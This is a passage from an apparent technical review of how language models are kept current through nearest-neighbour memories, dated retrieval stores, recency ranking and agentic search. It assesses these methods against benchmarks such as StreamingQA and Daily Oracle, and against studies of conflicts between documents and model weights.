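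The gated model did particularly well on the first mention of a known name in an article, such as "Jo Swinson", the British politician. The context window cannot help there because it does not yet contain the name. The store could supply the name only because it was in the training articles. Yogatama and colleagues did not add new text to the store during the test, although they note that this would be possible.

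### Memories that alter the weights

In the systems so far, the store supplies probabilities or vectors and the weights stay as they are. In *Memory-based Parameter Adaptation*, Sprechmann, Jayakumar and colleagues (2018) used the retrieved examples to alter the weights for a moment. For each prediction, their program finds the stored examples nearest to the current input, makes the model's last layer slightly better at predicting those examples, uses the altered layer once, and then discards the changes. The altered weights θˣ are those that make this sum small:

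‖θˣ − θ‖² ÷ 2α − Σ wₖ log p(vₖ | hₖ, θˣ)

The first term keeps θˣ close to the original weights θ. The second rewards giving high probability to the stored answers vₖ in their contexts hₖ, with a larger weight wₖ for nearer contexts. The program takes only a few steps towards the solution. Because this changes the model's weights, the model can generalise from the retrieved examples, whereas kNN-LM can only return the words they contain.

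The researchers compared the method with a neural cache on two small text collections, and both memories stored the test text as the model processed it. On Wall Street Journal articles, the model's perplexity was 59.6 on its own, 55.3 with the cache and 54.3 with temporary weight changes. On Wikipedia articles, the cache did better, lowering perplexity from 65.9 to 51.3, compared with 56.0 for the weight changes and 49.4 for both together. Adding the weight changes to the cache helped most with less frequent words. The researchers think this is probably because a cache boosts every recent word, including common ones that have little to do with the context.

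De Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning*, combined temporary and lasting changes. Their model, based on BERT, learned from a stream of labelled examples that came from one dataset after another, without being told when the dataset changed. It had to sort texts into categories or find answers in a passage, so the results are not about next-word prediction. Four design choices matter for any store of this type:

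- **What to write.** The program decides at random whether to store each new example. In early experiments, this beat rules that favoured surprising or easily forgotten examples. Storing only 10% of the examples lowered average accuracy on the sorting task from 70.6% to 67.6%.
- **Frozen keys.** A separate copy of BERT, whose weights never change, calculates the keys. If the keys came from the model that was learning, old and new keys would no longer be comparable, and searches would favour recent examples for the wrong reason.
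- **Replay.** After every 10,000 new examples, the program draws 100 old ones from the store at random and trains the model on them once. This changes the weights for good and protects earlier skills.
- **Local adaptation.** Before each prediction, the program retrieves the 32 nearest examples, adjusts the weights in 30 small steps, and restores them afterwards, much as in memory-based parameter adaptation.

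Without a store, the model averaged 18.4% on the sorting task, because it had forgotten most of the earlier datasets. Replay alone raised this to 57.8%, local adaptation alone to 68.8%, and the two together to 70.6%. A model trained on all the datasets at once, in mixed order, reached 73.6%. With replay, adapting to random examples instead of the nearest ones gave only 58.2%, so most of the benefit of adaptation came from using the nearest examples.

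| System | What happens to the weights in use |
|---|---|
| Neural cache, unbounded cache, kNN-LM | Nothing |
| Adaptive semiparametric model | Nothing, but the model has to be trained with its store first |
| Memory-based parameter adaptation | The last layer changes for one prediction and then reverts |
| Episodic memory of de Masson d'Autume and colleagues | They change for one prediction and revert, but replay and ordinary training also change them permanently |

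Only the last of these can suffer from catastrophic forgetting, which replay is meant to limit. kNN-LM also needs frozen keys. Its keys are the model's own vectors, so they stay valid as long as the model is frozen. A developer who moves to a new model has to run the whole collection through it again to rebuild the store.

### Storage and speed

A store with one record per word is very large. Junxian He and colleagues calculated that the 103 million records for WikiText-103 take up about 200 GB, because each key is 1,024 numbers of two bytes each. The words themselves would fit in less than 1 GB. At 500 words an article, 103 million words is only about 200,000 articles.

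Searching is slow as well. The model alone processed 3,847 words a second on the researchers' machine, and kNN-LM processed 277. Even that speed required compressed keys and approximate distances, which raised perplexity from 16.12 to 16.65. With exact distances, read from disk, the system processed less than one word a second.

He and colleagues then tried to make the system faster. They trained a small network to judge when a search is worthwhile, merged similar records that had the same next word, and shortened the keys from 1,024 numbers to 512. These changes together raised the speed to 1,835 words a second with almost no increase in perplexity (16.67). The program could skip half of all searches on WikiText-103, but on legal text, which the model had not been trained on, it could skip only a tenth before perplexity got worse. Recent news probably falls in between, because the searches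 that matter are those for information the weights do not contain.

### Rare words, grammar and reasoning

Khandelwal and colleagues looked by hand at cases in which the memory did much better than the model, and found mostly rare patterns: names, facts and near-copies of stored sentences. In one case, a sentence about Anzac Day had a near-copy in the training text, and the memory gave the next word, "honour", a probability of 0.995, while the model gave it 0.025. These cases were chosen because the memory did better, so they don't show how it does on rare words in general. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* and found that kNN-LM mainly helped with frequent words and did not improve the prediction of low-frequency ones.

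Liu and Kim (2026) report a more favourable result from a related experiment in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*. They showed models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often the models gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Models do worse on this when the sentences contain rare words, even if the grammar is the same. The experiment drew on a theory that one system in the brain quickly stores single experiences and another slowly extracts general patterns. Liu and Kim used kNN-LM as a stand-in for the first system.

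They tested a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on web text, and a much smaller one trained on 50 million words of the kind of language children hear. The store held training text. Adding it raised the larger model's accuracy on relative clauses from 0.41, which is worse than guessing, to 0.70 with rare words, and from 0.89 to 0.95 with common ones. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.83 with rare words and fell from 0.96 to 0.95 with common ones. The gap between rare and common words narrowed but did not close in either model, for any of the three kinds of grammar tested.

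Most of the benefit came from retrieving sentences with the same structure. When Liu and Kim searched by word meaning alone, the results were mostly no better than without a store, and often worse. They also found that 16 neighbours worked better for rare words than 1 or 1,024, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues found that perplexity kept improving up to 1,024. The best settings seem to depend on what the memory is for.

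The two results on rare words are compatible because Nishida and colleagues measured the probability of the rare word itself, while Liu and Kim tested whether a model correctly handles a sentence that contains rare words. The emerging new words from the previous section are a third case. A name such as Varga's is absent from the training text but may occur thousands of times in a store of this month's news. Neither result shows how well kNN-LM would predict such a name.

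A more basic limitation for forecasting is that kNN-LM does not combine evidence from different articles. In the earlier example of the minister, when the model is about to answer "Yes" or "No", the nearest stored contexts will be other questions or sentences with similar wording, and their next words reflect how those cases turned out. An article about an inquiry into the minister's expenses ought to lower the probability of "Yes", but kNN-LM has split it into hundreds of separate records, each of which can only raise the probability of the word that came next in that article. Nothing in the formula weighs the inquiry against the coalition partner's demand. This limitation is inferred from how kNN-LM works, since Khandelwal and colleagues measured only perplexity. Placing whole articles in the context window avoids the problem, because the model can then read them together.

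### Training a model to consult the recent past

In kNN-LM, the model never learns to use its store. The adaptive semiparametric model does, but its training and its store end on the same date. In *Learning to Query History*, Gammell, Thapaliya and colleagues (2026) trained a system to use a record that continues to grow after training ends. The system is a classifier, which assigns inputs to categories, rather than a language model. It is meant for problems such as fraud, where patterns change as people adapt.

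The system receives a new input and a long history of earlier inputs with their correct labels. One part generates search queries from the input and uses them to retrieve a few items from the history, and a second part predicts the label from the input and those items. The researchers trained both parts together, so the system learned what to search for based on whether its predictions were correct. The history can stay on an ordinary disk, with only a short key for each item in the processor's memory. After the training cutoff, new labelled examples go into the history and the weights stay fixed.

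In one test, the correct label was hidden in a single item of the history, and the system learned to find it. In another, the researchers trained the system on Amazon electronics reviews from before 2014 to predict whether a review was positive. To create a sudden change, they counted reviews with more than three stars as positive before 2014 and reviews with more than one star as positive afterwards. Both the system with access to history and a standard classifier lost accuracy after 2014, but the system with access to history lost less.

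The system became more robust only when it retrieved past labels without their reviews, not when it retrieved both. One explanation is that the labels alone showed that positive reviews had become more common, a change in the base rate, and that the system learned little about the new relation between a review's text and its label. Training was also delicate, because the system tended to ignore the history early on. Gammell and colleagues suggest combining their method with occasional weight updates, so that developers need to retrain less often.

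## Storing dated documents and finding the right ones

Because kNN-LM cannot weigh one article against another, developers now usually place the articles themselves in the context window, as in the minister example. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. According to a survey by V, MacAvaney and Anand (2026), most such systems search once and then answer, so the model can use only what that search finds.

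### From the archive to the context window

*Point-in-Time Financial RAG with Frozen LLMs and Market-Feedback Adaptive Retrieval* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) describes a system with typical steps. Whenever a news item about a company appears, a frozen model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the evidence and predicts whether the company's shares will do unusually well or badly compared with the market over the next one, three and five trading days.

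The store holds news about 89 companies and the reports they filed with the American financial regulator. Collecting news from many sources brings in many copies, because newspapers reprint agency stories. If five copies of one story fill the five places in the context window, the model gets only one article's worth of information. The program therefore drops items that share a web address or a title with the news item in question, or that belong to the same cluster of near-copies. It also splits filings into short passages, because a long report covers many subjects and only a page may be relevant. Each passage is stamped with the time it became public.

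The system then indexes the passages and searches them using the news item itself as the query. It removes every passage that became public after the moment of prediction before scoring the rest. It filters first because it rescales each score relative to the other candidates, so a later document could change the ranking even if the model never read it. The system then ranks the 20 best candidates again and puts the top five in the context window, each with a label that the model can cite. About 88% of the labels the model cited were valid.

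The frozen model often writes the search queries for a forecasting question, even though its picture of the world is out of date. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search while it forecasts. Their paper, *Do Your Own Research*, reproduces the model's work on whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The prompt gave the as-of date, 11 June 2026, but the model searched for "Trump 2024 campaign Iran policy foreign position", found an August 2024 article about the upcoming election, and listed what Trump would do if elected as an uncertainty. Its forecast of 0.20 scored well because no meeting took place, but it relied on news that was 22 months old.

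### The dates on an article

A text's publication date is when people could first read it, its event date is when the things it describes happened or will happen, and its last-edit date is when someone last changed it. A question can also have a date. *Re3* (Cao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of where the film director Lotte Reiniger lived in 1935. The right text is the one about 1935, whenever it was published, and a very similar sentence about 1938 is wrong. A question about how many students return to a certain college for a second year needs the newest version of the college's page. A question about the weather needs the latest forecast for the right day.

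Filing a document under the date of the event it describes can give a forecaster information before it was published. Economic figures for a month or quarter come out weeks after it ends, so a store that files first-quarter growth under 31 March gives a forecaster on 1 April a number that nobody had yet published. *History Rhymes* (Khanna, Berger and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by holding back inflation figures for 10 business days, unemployment for 5 and economic growth for 30.

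The opposite mistake is to treat the publication date as the event date. A profile of the minister from June may recall an inquiry that the minister survived years ago, and a model that knows only the June date could take it for a new one. Last-edit dates cause trouble in both directions. If a newspaper corrects a spelling mistake in an old article and the store records the date of the correction, the article looks fresh. If the store keeps the original date of a March article to which an editor added the minister's resignation in July, a forecast as of June can draw on the resignation. For this reason Afifi and colleagues give their model each Wikipedia page as it stood on the as-of date. (Search tools can let later information through in other ways too.)

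Some stores also sort documents by the date they added them. One method in *When Old Facts Return* (2026) does this. Under such a rule, an old page moves to the top when a program collects it again. Even the right kind of date may not be precise enough. Zhao and Welsch use the minute the regulator accepted a filing, because the filing date alone cannot show whether investors had the document before the market closed.

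### Matching words and matching meaning

Keyword search looks for passages that contain the words of the query. The standard formula, BM25, weights rare words more heavily than common ones, adds less to the score for each repetition, and adjusts for passage length. Vector search uses a trained model, called an encoder, to turn the query and every passage into vectors, and ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the query, which is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. It can match "the minister's expenses" with an article about claims for a second home, although the two share no important word.

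For news, keyword search has the advantage that a name nobody knew last month is a rare word, and so a strong clue, as soon as the first article containing it enters the store. An encoder, however, has a training cutoff. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) tested blends of an encoder adapted to 2018 and one adapted to 2021 on collections of different ages. Retrieval worked best with the 2018 encoder alone on the older MS MARCO collection, and with 70% of the weight on the 2021 encoder on Climate-FEVER, from 2020. If developers freeze the encoder along with the language model, both become outdated. Replacing the encoder means recalculating every vector in the store, as with the keys of kNN-LM.

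Many systems combine the two methods. Zhao and Welsch rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 among the candidates for each query, then average them.

### Counting age against an article

Neither method takes account of dates. A simple remedy is to multiply the similarity by a factor that halves at a fixed interval, the half-life:

score = similarity × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

With a half-life of 30 days, two articles might score as follows.

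| Similarity | Age | Age factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60 days | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 3 days | 0.93 | 0.65 |

This suits the question of who holds an office today. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives a medical example in which a doctor asks about a patient's current status, and the records of the old and new treatments both have a similarity of 0.8. The new record is 10 days old, so the age factor lowers its score only to 0.72, and it ranks ahead of the old one.

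Suppose the question is whether the minister will still be in office on 31 December. The 60-day-old article reports that the coalition parties have agreed to exchange ministries on 1 November, and the three-day-old one reports that the minister opened a bridge. The older article nearly settles the question, but the bridge article ranks first. Even a perfect similarity of 1 would give the older article a score of only 0.25, which is too low to change the order. It would rank first only if the half-life were longer than about 296 days. At that half-life, a month-old report loses only 7% of its score, which may be too little to rank reports of a new office-holder above reports of the old one.

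In *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, Grofsky (2025) adds the age factor instead of multiplying by it:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

Age can now lower an article's score by at most 0.3. With the same half-life of 30 days, the two articles score 0.64 and 0.77, so the bridge article still ranks first, but an older article with a similarity of 1 would rank just above it.

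Grofsky tested this kind of ranking on security records, including 4,500 descriptions of software flaws, and checked whether the newest relevant record reached the top ten. With similarity alone, it did for none of the five queries. With a half-life of 14 days and the weights above, it did for two. Raising the weight on age from 0.3 to 0.7 increased this to three, but the share of relevant records in the top ten fell to 68%, from 84% with similarity alone. Settings that worked on one collection failed on another. On a log of 850,000 computer logins, the default settings never found the newest event, while a half-life of three days with more weight on age always did. Five queries is a very small sample, and the newest record may not be the most useful one.

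To save time, many systems pick the 50 most similar passages first and apply the age factor only to those. In Grofsky's test, the newest relevant record was among the 50 most similar for only one query in five, so re-ranking could not have found it for the rest. Cao and colleagues' system works in this order, with 50 candidates by default, and may lose recent news in the same way.

The right half-life also depends on the subject. In *Chronofy* (2026), the best decay rate ranged from 0 (no penalty for age) for stable medical diagnoses to 10 for political events. Ranking by recency alone did worse than a learned decay rate in every experiment. Cao and colleagues' system learned during training how to balance similarity and time. It ranked the right document first for 92% of questions about a particular date, but for only 65% of those that required the newest of several versions.

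These mistakes matter because the model does not reliably detect them. *HoH* (2025) added time to its ranking and still found a nearly 50% chance of outdated information among the top five passages. Outdated passages also harmed the models' answers far more than merely distracting ones did. Sorting by date does not solve the problem, because it can push out relevant documents and because old facts can become true again. If the minister resigns in April and returns in June, a program that has marked "is minister" as superseded is wrong from June onwards.

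### Looking for precedents

The article about the coalition agreement was old but concerned the right minister. A forecaster can also learn from texts about other people in similar situations, such as earlier ministers who faced an inquiry, because they help in estimating the base rate. An age factor ranks such texts low, so a search for precedents needs a different measure of similarity.

Khanna and colleagues tried this on share prices and called their method macro-contextual retrieval. For each trading day, they combined a vector of the previous day's headlines with four economic indicators: inflation, unemployment, economic growth, and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For a new day, the program finds the five most similar earlier days between 2007 and 2023 and averages their headline vectors. A simple statistical classifier uses this average and recent price data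 to predict whether the next day's opening price will be above the previous close. They trained the classifier on the S&P 500 index and did not update it afterward.

The method was tested on two stocks, Apple and Exxon Mobil, over 2024. On Apple, it was the only one of five methods whose gains exceeded its losses, with a ratio of 1.18, although it predicted the right direction on only 45% of days. On Exxon, the ratio was 1.16, but a method that used only price data also made money and had a much better return for its risk (a Sharpe ratio of 1.39 against 0.61). These figures exclude trading costs.

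The retrieved precedents also look weak. Khanna and colleagues list nine matches for three dates in January, February and September 2024. All nine come from the same four days in 2018 and 2020, and each has a headline similarity of about 0.965. The search seems to have barely distinguished one day's news from another's. It also returns only the headlines from those earlier days, not what the market did next, which is what a forecaster most needs from a precedent.

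### Learning which sources to trust

Instead of fixing in advance which documents are useful, a system can learn this from forecasts that have been settled. Zhao and Welsch do so without touching the language model. Their program keeps a small table that they call a source memory. It has one cell for each combination of source (news or company filings), type of event (such as a lawsuit or an earnings report) and forecast period. When the period is over, the program compares the prediction with what the shares did. If the prediction was right, the sources that the model cited gain credit in the relevant cell, and if it was wrong, they lose credit. With *a* for the credits and *b* for the debits, the usefulness of a source is

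u = (a + 1) ÷ (a + b + 2)

This starts at 0.5 and moves up or down with experience. The program then adjusts each passage's relevance score r, which lies between 0 and 1:

score = r + 0.3 × [n ÷ (n + 30)] × (u − 0.5), where n = a + b

The fraction in square brackets keeps a cell with little experience close to neutral, and the program also limits the product of the last two factors to at most 0.2 in either direction. Suppose that company filings about lawsuits have 60 credits and 30 debits. Then u is 0.663, the bracket is 0.75, and a filing about a lawsuit gains 0.037. An adjustment this small mostly decides between passages that are about equally relevant. (The system averages the adjustments over its three forecast periods.)

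The test used 112,640 news items up to 2023. The memory started empty in January 2021 and learned only from predictions whose periods had already ended. The score was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare outcomes the same weight as common ones.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Frozen model, no memory | 0.438 |
| Frozen model, source memory | 0.471 |
| Frozen model, memory fed with shuffled outcomes | 0.441 |
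| Model with extra training, no memory | 0.452 |
| Model with extra training, source memory | 0.468 |

The gain nearly disappears when the outcomes are shuffled, so it comes from the feedback rather than from re-ranking itself. Training the model on 2019's outcomes helped less than the memory did, and using both was no better than using the memory alone.

However, Llama 3.1 8B may have been trained on articles about the whole test period, because its training data runs to December 2023 (Zhang, Abbood and colleagues, 2025, *The Power of Simplicity in LLM-Based Event Forecasting*). Every row of the comparison shares this advantage, so the differences between rows are more trustworthy than the scores.

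The method also needs many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Thousands of share price forecasts can be checked each month, while a question about a minister may take half a year to resolve. The program also retrieves a source more often if it does well early on, which gives that source more chances to earn credit. Zhao and Welsch reduce this effect but do not remove it. The memory measures past usefulness, so a truthful source that repeats what investors already know would score badly.

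### One search or many

A system that retrieves articles only once must choose its search queries before reading any of them. If the first articles reveal that a coalition partner wants a minister out, a person would next look up that party's plans. An agent, a model that can call tools repeatedly and choose each step after seeing the last result, can run this follow-up search. Each step costs money because the model has to process the growing context again.

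Zhang and colleagues, in a paper at the 2025 REALM workshop on language agents, found that models forecast better when they were given information once than when they searched for it over several steps. They used MIRAI, a test in which a model predicts what kinds of event will occur between two countries, such as a public statement or a threat, given a database of past events and news from 2023. In the agent version, the model alternated between reasoning and calls to the database, usually making three or four calls per question. In the one-round version, a program fetched a fixed set of information and the model answered at once. On 100 questions about the next day, GPT-4o-mini scored 38.5 out of 100 in the agent version and 43.8 in the best one-round version, which used about a tenth as many tokens. Llama 3 70B scored 41.8 and 47.1.

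The researchers also gave each model everything its agent version had retrieved, in a single prompt. GPT-4o-mini and both Llama models did better on next-day questions this way, so the agent's written reasoning seems to have caused part of the loss. Adding the reasoning back hurt the smaller models, but Llama 3 70B handled it.

Generalising from this to news would be a mistake, because most of the useful information in MIRAI is a count of past events. A large part of the models' predictions were the event type that appeared most often in the context. One query fetches that count, so further searches have little to add. Article titles on their own were nearly useless, partly because the models struggled to translate them into the benchmark's event codes. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and the Llama models' training data extended past the November 2023 events they had to predict.

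Results from 2026 suggest that newer models make better use of search, though these results mostly compare searching with not searching. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), search improved the Brier score of GPT-5.4 from 0.240 to 0.181 but worsened that of the older GPT-4o from 0.258 to 0.273. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on questions from 150 prediction markets, where people bet on events, at five points in each market's life. The models could search any number of times, but only for pages from before the as-of date. Search improved all ten models' forecasts overall but worsened them in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and point in time. It helped every model on economic questions but harmed seven of the ten on politics, where GPT-5.2 went from matching the market to doing far worse.

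Lee and colleagues also counted searches. They scored the model as 1 minus the ratio of its Brier score to the market's, so a positive number means the model beat the market.

| Searches by Claude Opus 4.5 | Forecasts | Score against the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 48 | −0.811 |
| 4 to 7 | 152 | +0.109 |
| 8 to 12 | 238 | +0.007 |
| 13 or more | 312 | −0.115 |

The model chose how many times to search and may have searched most on the questions it found hardest, so the table doesn't show that four to seven searches are best.

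Training can change how a model searches. Afifi and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 settled market questions, rewarding it according to the Brier score of its forecasts. Its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, mainly because it stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its Brier score of 0.254 on 265 later questions was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 0.5, and the market scored 0.189, so the trained model was not yet a useful forecaster on these questions.

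Repeated search still adds to the cost of forecasting. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), agents forecast the results of AI training runs, and letting them search raised the cost per question from $0.17 to $0.58 with Claude Opus 5 and from $0.08 to $0.13 with GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, using search to make fresh forecasts on a thousand questions every day would add $410 a day with Opus 5 and $50 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

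## What a current store repairs and what stays out of date

The model that reads the search results still has old weights, however good the search is. To measure the effect, researchers have to give the same questions and documents to a model with old weights and a model with new ones. *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison with models that are small by today's standards, but few later studies have made one as clean.

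### Updating the store, the weights or both

The store in StreamingQA holds about 11 million English news articles from 2007 to 2020, each with its publication date. Each question is dated too. One, from 30 May 2020, asks what Donald Trump calls his plan to speed up the development of a Covid-19 vaccine. The answer, Operation Warp Speed, comes from an article published eleven days earlier. Annotators wrote about 8,800 of the test questions, and a large language model wrote another 27,600. None requires a forecast, because every answer is already in an article. About half concern news from the month before the question date, and the rest go back as far as 2007.

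The researchers grouped the questions by quarter of 2020 and updated their systems during the year. Each system started with weights trained on news up to the end of 2019. In the first condition, they added 2020 articles to the search index and left the weights unchanged. In the second, they also trained the model further on each month's articles. In the third, they replaced the model with one trained from scratch on news up to the end of 2020.

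They built two systems. One used a Transformer-XL model with 448 million weights, which took in 20 retrieved passages one at a time. The other, Fusion-in-Decoder, used Google's T5 model and took in 64 passages together. (T5 already had general training, so "retrained" here means one long round of further training on all the news, 2020 included.) The score, F1, measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, from 0 to 1. These are the results on the machine-written questions about recent news:

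| What the model had in its context | Old weights | Further monthly training | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents (Transformer-XL) | 0.182 | 0.229 | 0.239 |
| 20 passages (Transformer-XL) | 0.339 | 0.338 | 0.369 |
| 64 passages (Fusion-in-Decoder) | 0.562 | 0.578 | 0.570 |
| The correct passage (Fusion-in-Decoder) | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.734 |

Human annotators scored 0.774.

Updating a system's store can improve its score far more than retraining its weights. Fusion-in-Decoder scored 0.341 with old weights and a store that ended one quarter before the question. Adding the current quarter's articles raised the score to 0.565, and retraining the weights as well raised it to 0.575, so the store accounted for more than nine tenths of the gain. The Transformer-XL system scored 0.246, 0.337 and 0.367 under the same three conditions, with the store accounting for about three quarters of the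 gain. Fusion-in-Decoder scored only 0.344 when it was retrained but its store was still a quarter behind.

A model with old weights still did worse than a retrained one in both systems. Monthly training closed the gap in Fusion-in-Decoder, with each month taking only a twentieth of the training steps of a full retraining, but it did not help the Transformer-XL system when that system had documents.

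### Famous names and failed searches

Once Fusion-in-Decoder had the correct passage, the advantage of retrained weights shrank to 0.007. On questions about older news, most of which was in the old weights' training data, the advantage was 0.006. Because it was nearly the same on old and new subjects, it probably has little to do with age. Liška and colleagues conclude that newer weights mainly make up for errors in retrieval.

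Those errors are more common for well-known names. As the names in a question became more frequent in the news, the rate at which the search put the right passage first fell by 5 percentage points. A search for a president returns thousands of similar articles, while a search for a little-known chief executive may return three, including the right one. The model's weights, by contrast, do better on well-known names. Without documents, the StreamingQA models scored about 10 points higher on questions with frequent names than on those with rare ones, in line with the results of Fabre and colleagues on popular subjects.

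Old weights do the most harm to predictions about the people and places that the news names most often. When the answer was a name that appeared often in 2020, the retrained model without documents beat the old one by 10 to 15%. For rarer names, most of the improvement came from the updated index. A current store should therefore help more with questions about a junior minister than about the prime minister, even though the prime minister gets far more coverage.

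The search also worked much better with dates. The researchers trained one version of their encoder on questions and articles that began with their dates, and another on the same text without dates. On questions about recent news, the median gap between the publication dates of the retrieved article and the correct one was 41 days with dates and 1,101 days, about three years, without. The correct passage was among the top 20 for 57% of questions with dates and 43% without. For questions from the last quarter of 2020, the encoder with dates still returned a cluster of articles from the last quarter of 2019, perhaps because it matched the season but not the year.

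Dates did not help with questions about the more distant past. Those questions often contain a second date, as in "13 years ago", and the researchers suspect that the encoder confused it with the date the question was asked. Fusion-in-Decoder scored 0.469 on questions with an absolute date such as "in May 2017" and 0.359 on those with a relative date.

### Forecasting questions from five years of news

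StreamingQA tests whether a system can find a fact that has already been reported. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) comes closer to testing forecasting. Its benchmark, Daily Oracle, turns each day's news into questions phrased as if the event were still to come. A language model writes questions about the new event in each of six articles a day, taken from outlets such as CNN and NPR, and another model removes bad questions. One question asks whether a US House committee will vote unanimously to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. The version analysed in the paper has 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024, of which 16,783 are true-or-false and 14,727 have four options.

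In one of three test setups, eight models answered questions without documents. Between the start and the end of the period, their average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing would give 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%.

In the second test, a keyword search supplied five articles, cut to 512 words each. The search stopped at the day before the event, and in each run the researchers also set a fixed cutoff date for the articles. For Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, accuracy rose as that cutoff moved later. As soon as the questions passed the cutoff, accuracy fell below that of a run in which the articles continued up to the day before each event. Older articles sometimes lowered accuracy. Llama 3 8B could do worse with articles from before its own training cutoff than with none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet,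 the strongest model in the study, did worse with articles than without. Accuracy still declined over the five years wherever the researchers set the cutoff for articles.

In the third test, the models had the article each question came from, so they only had to read off the answer. Accuracy reached about 90%, but for most models it still declined slightly as the articles became more recent.

Dai and colleagues attribute this remaining decline to outdated internal representations. They argue that weights trained on old text handle new text less well even when the context contains all the information needed, so developers have to keep training the model. If they are right, a store cannot fully repair a frozen model.

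### Other reasons for the decline

Part of the fall in accuracy without documents comes from comparing questions the model may answer from memory with questions it has to predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training cutoff is April 2024, so almost every question from 2020 to 2023 is about something its training text may have reported. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 81% in 2020 to 64% in 2024. GPT-3.5 is better evidence about ageing because its cutoff is September 2021, which leaves three full years of later questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy was nearly flat over those years, at 44.4% in 2022, 41.5% in 2023 and 43.1% in 2024, and its true-or-false accuracy fell by about three points.

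Memory may also explain some of the decline in accuracy when the model is given an article containing the answer. If the article is from 2020, the model may have been trained on other reports of the same event, so it can draw on memory as well as the article. If the article is from 2024, the model may have only the article to go on. Accuracy would then fall as the articles' dates approach the cutoff, even if the model handled newer text as well as older text.

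Refusals also lowered the scores. The researchers counted replies such as "I cannot predict the future" as wrong, and Mixtral refused 14 to 28% of questions without documents, 3 to 15% with retrieved articles and at most 4% when given the article containing the answer. This explains how Mixtral could score below chance on true-or-false questions, but not the decline in accuracy, which remained when the researchers excluded refusals.

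The questions may have changed. From October 2024, two newer models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, wrote and filtered them. The newer models cover only the last three of the 60 months, so they cannot have caused the earlier decline, but they do affect the end of the series, where the 50.7% comes from. The mix of subjects stayed fairly stable, but nobody measured whether the news had become harder to predict or the questions harder to read.

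Dai and colleagues also tested the models without documents on questions people had submitted to forecasting platforms, and found no clear trend in accuracy. They attribute this to poor questions and thin coverage, with only 26 usable questions a month before October 2022. That is plausible, but it is still unclear how much of the smooth decline in Daily Oracle depends on how its questions were made.

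Daily Oracle has no control like the one in StreamingQA, which tested a model of the same design with newer weights on the same questions. In tests with such a control, older weights reduced accuracy very little once the right text was in the context. The loss was almost zero in StreamingQA, and there was none in the reading test of Lazaridou and colleagues. Both tests compared weights only about a year apart, so the effect could be larger after three or four years. Outdated representations remain a possible cause of the small decline in reading accuracy in Daily Oracle, but the study does not isolate their effect.

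### When a document contradicts the weights

A model can also answer from its weights even when the right article is in its context. For example, if Lund was finance minister throughout the training text, the model may still name Lund after reading an article from last week that says Varga has taken over. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict, and until recently their measurements of it disagreed widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) traces part of the disagreement to how earlier researchers made their contradictory documents. When they swapped one name for another in an existing passage, leaving details that still fitted the original name, models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. When they used fluent text written to support the new answer, models gave that answer about 96% of the time.

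Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions of fact, such as who directed a certain film. Each model saw a one-sentence document with a false answer. In a second version, the conversation contained the model's earlier answer, and the user then presented the document as a new source that disagreed. In a third, run on 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might be wrong. The table gives the share of answers that followed the document.

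| Model | Document alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When the prompt instead told the models to use only the document, they followed it practically every time.

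The documents in this experiment were false, so following them was a mistake. With a store of recent news, users usually want the model to follow the document, so the first column is encouraging. The second column suggests a risk in asking a model for an initial forecast and then showing it the news in the same conversation. After giving its own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the document for 95% of the most obscure subjects but 72% of the most popular, measured by Wikipedia page views. A document is therefore least likely to correct the model on famous subjects, where outdated weights do the most harm.

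Unlike a film's director, the holder of an office can change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote lecture on this line of research, reports that a document is less likely to change a model's answer when the fact is of a kind that changes or that people dispute. This predicted the outcome better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, using the number of edits to a subject's entry in the database Wikidata as a rough measure of change, but nearly all the facts in that test were permanent. The evidence from changing facts is more relevant to news.

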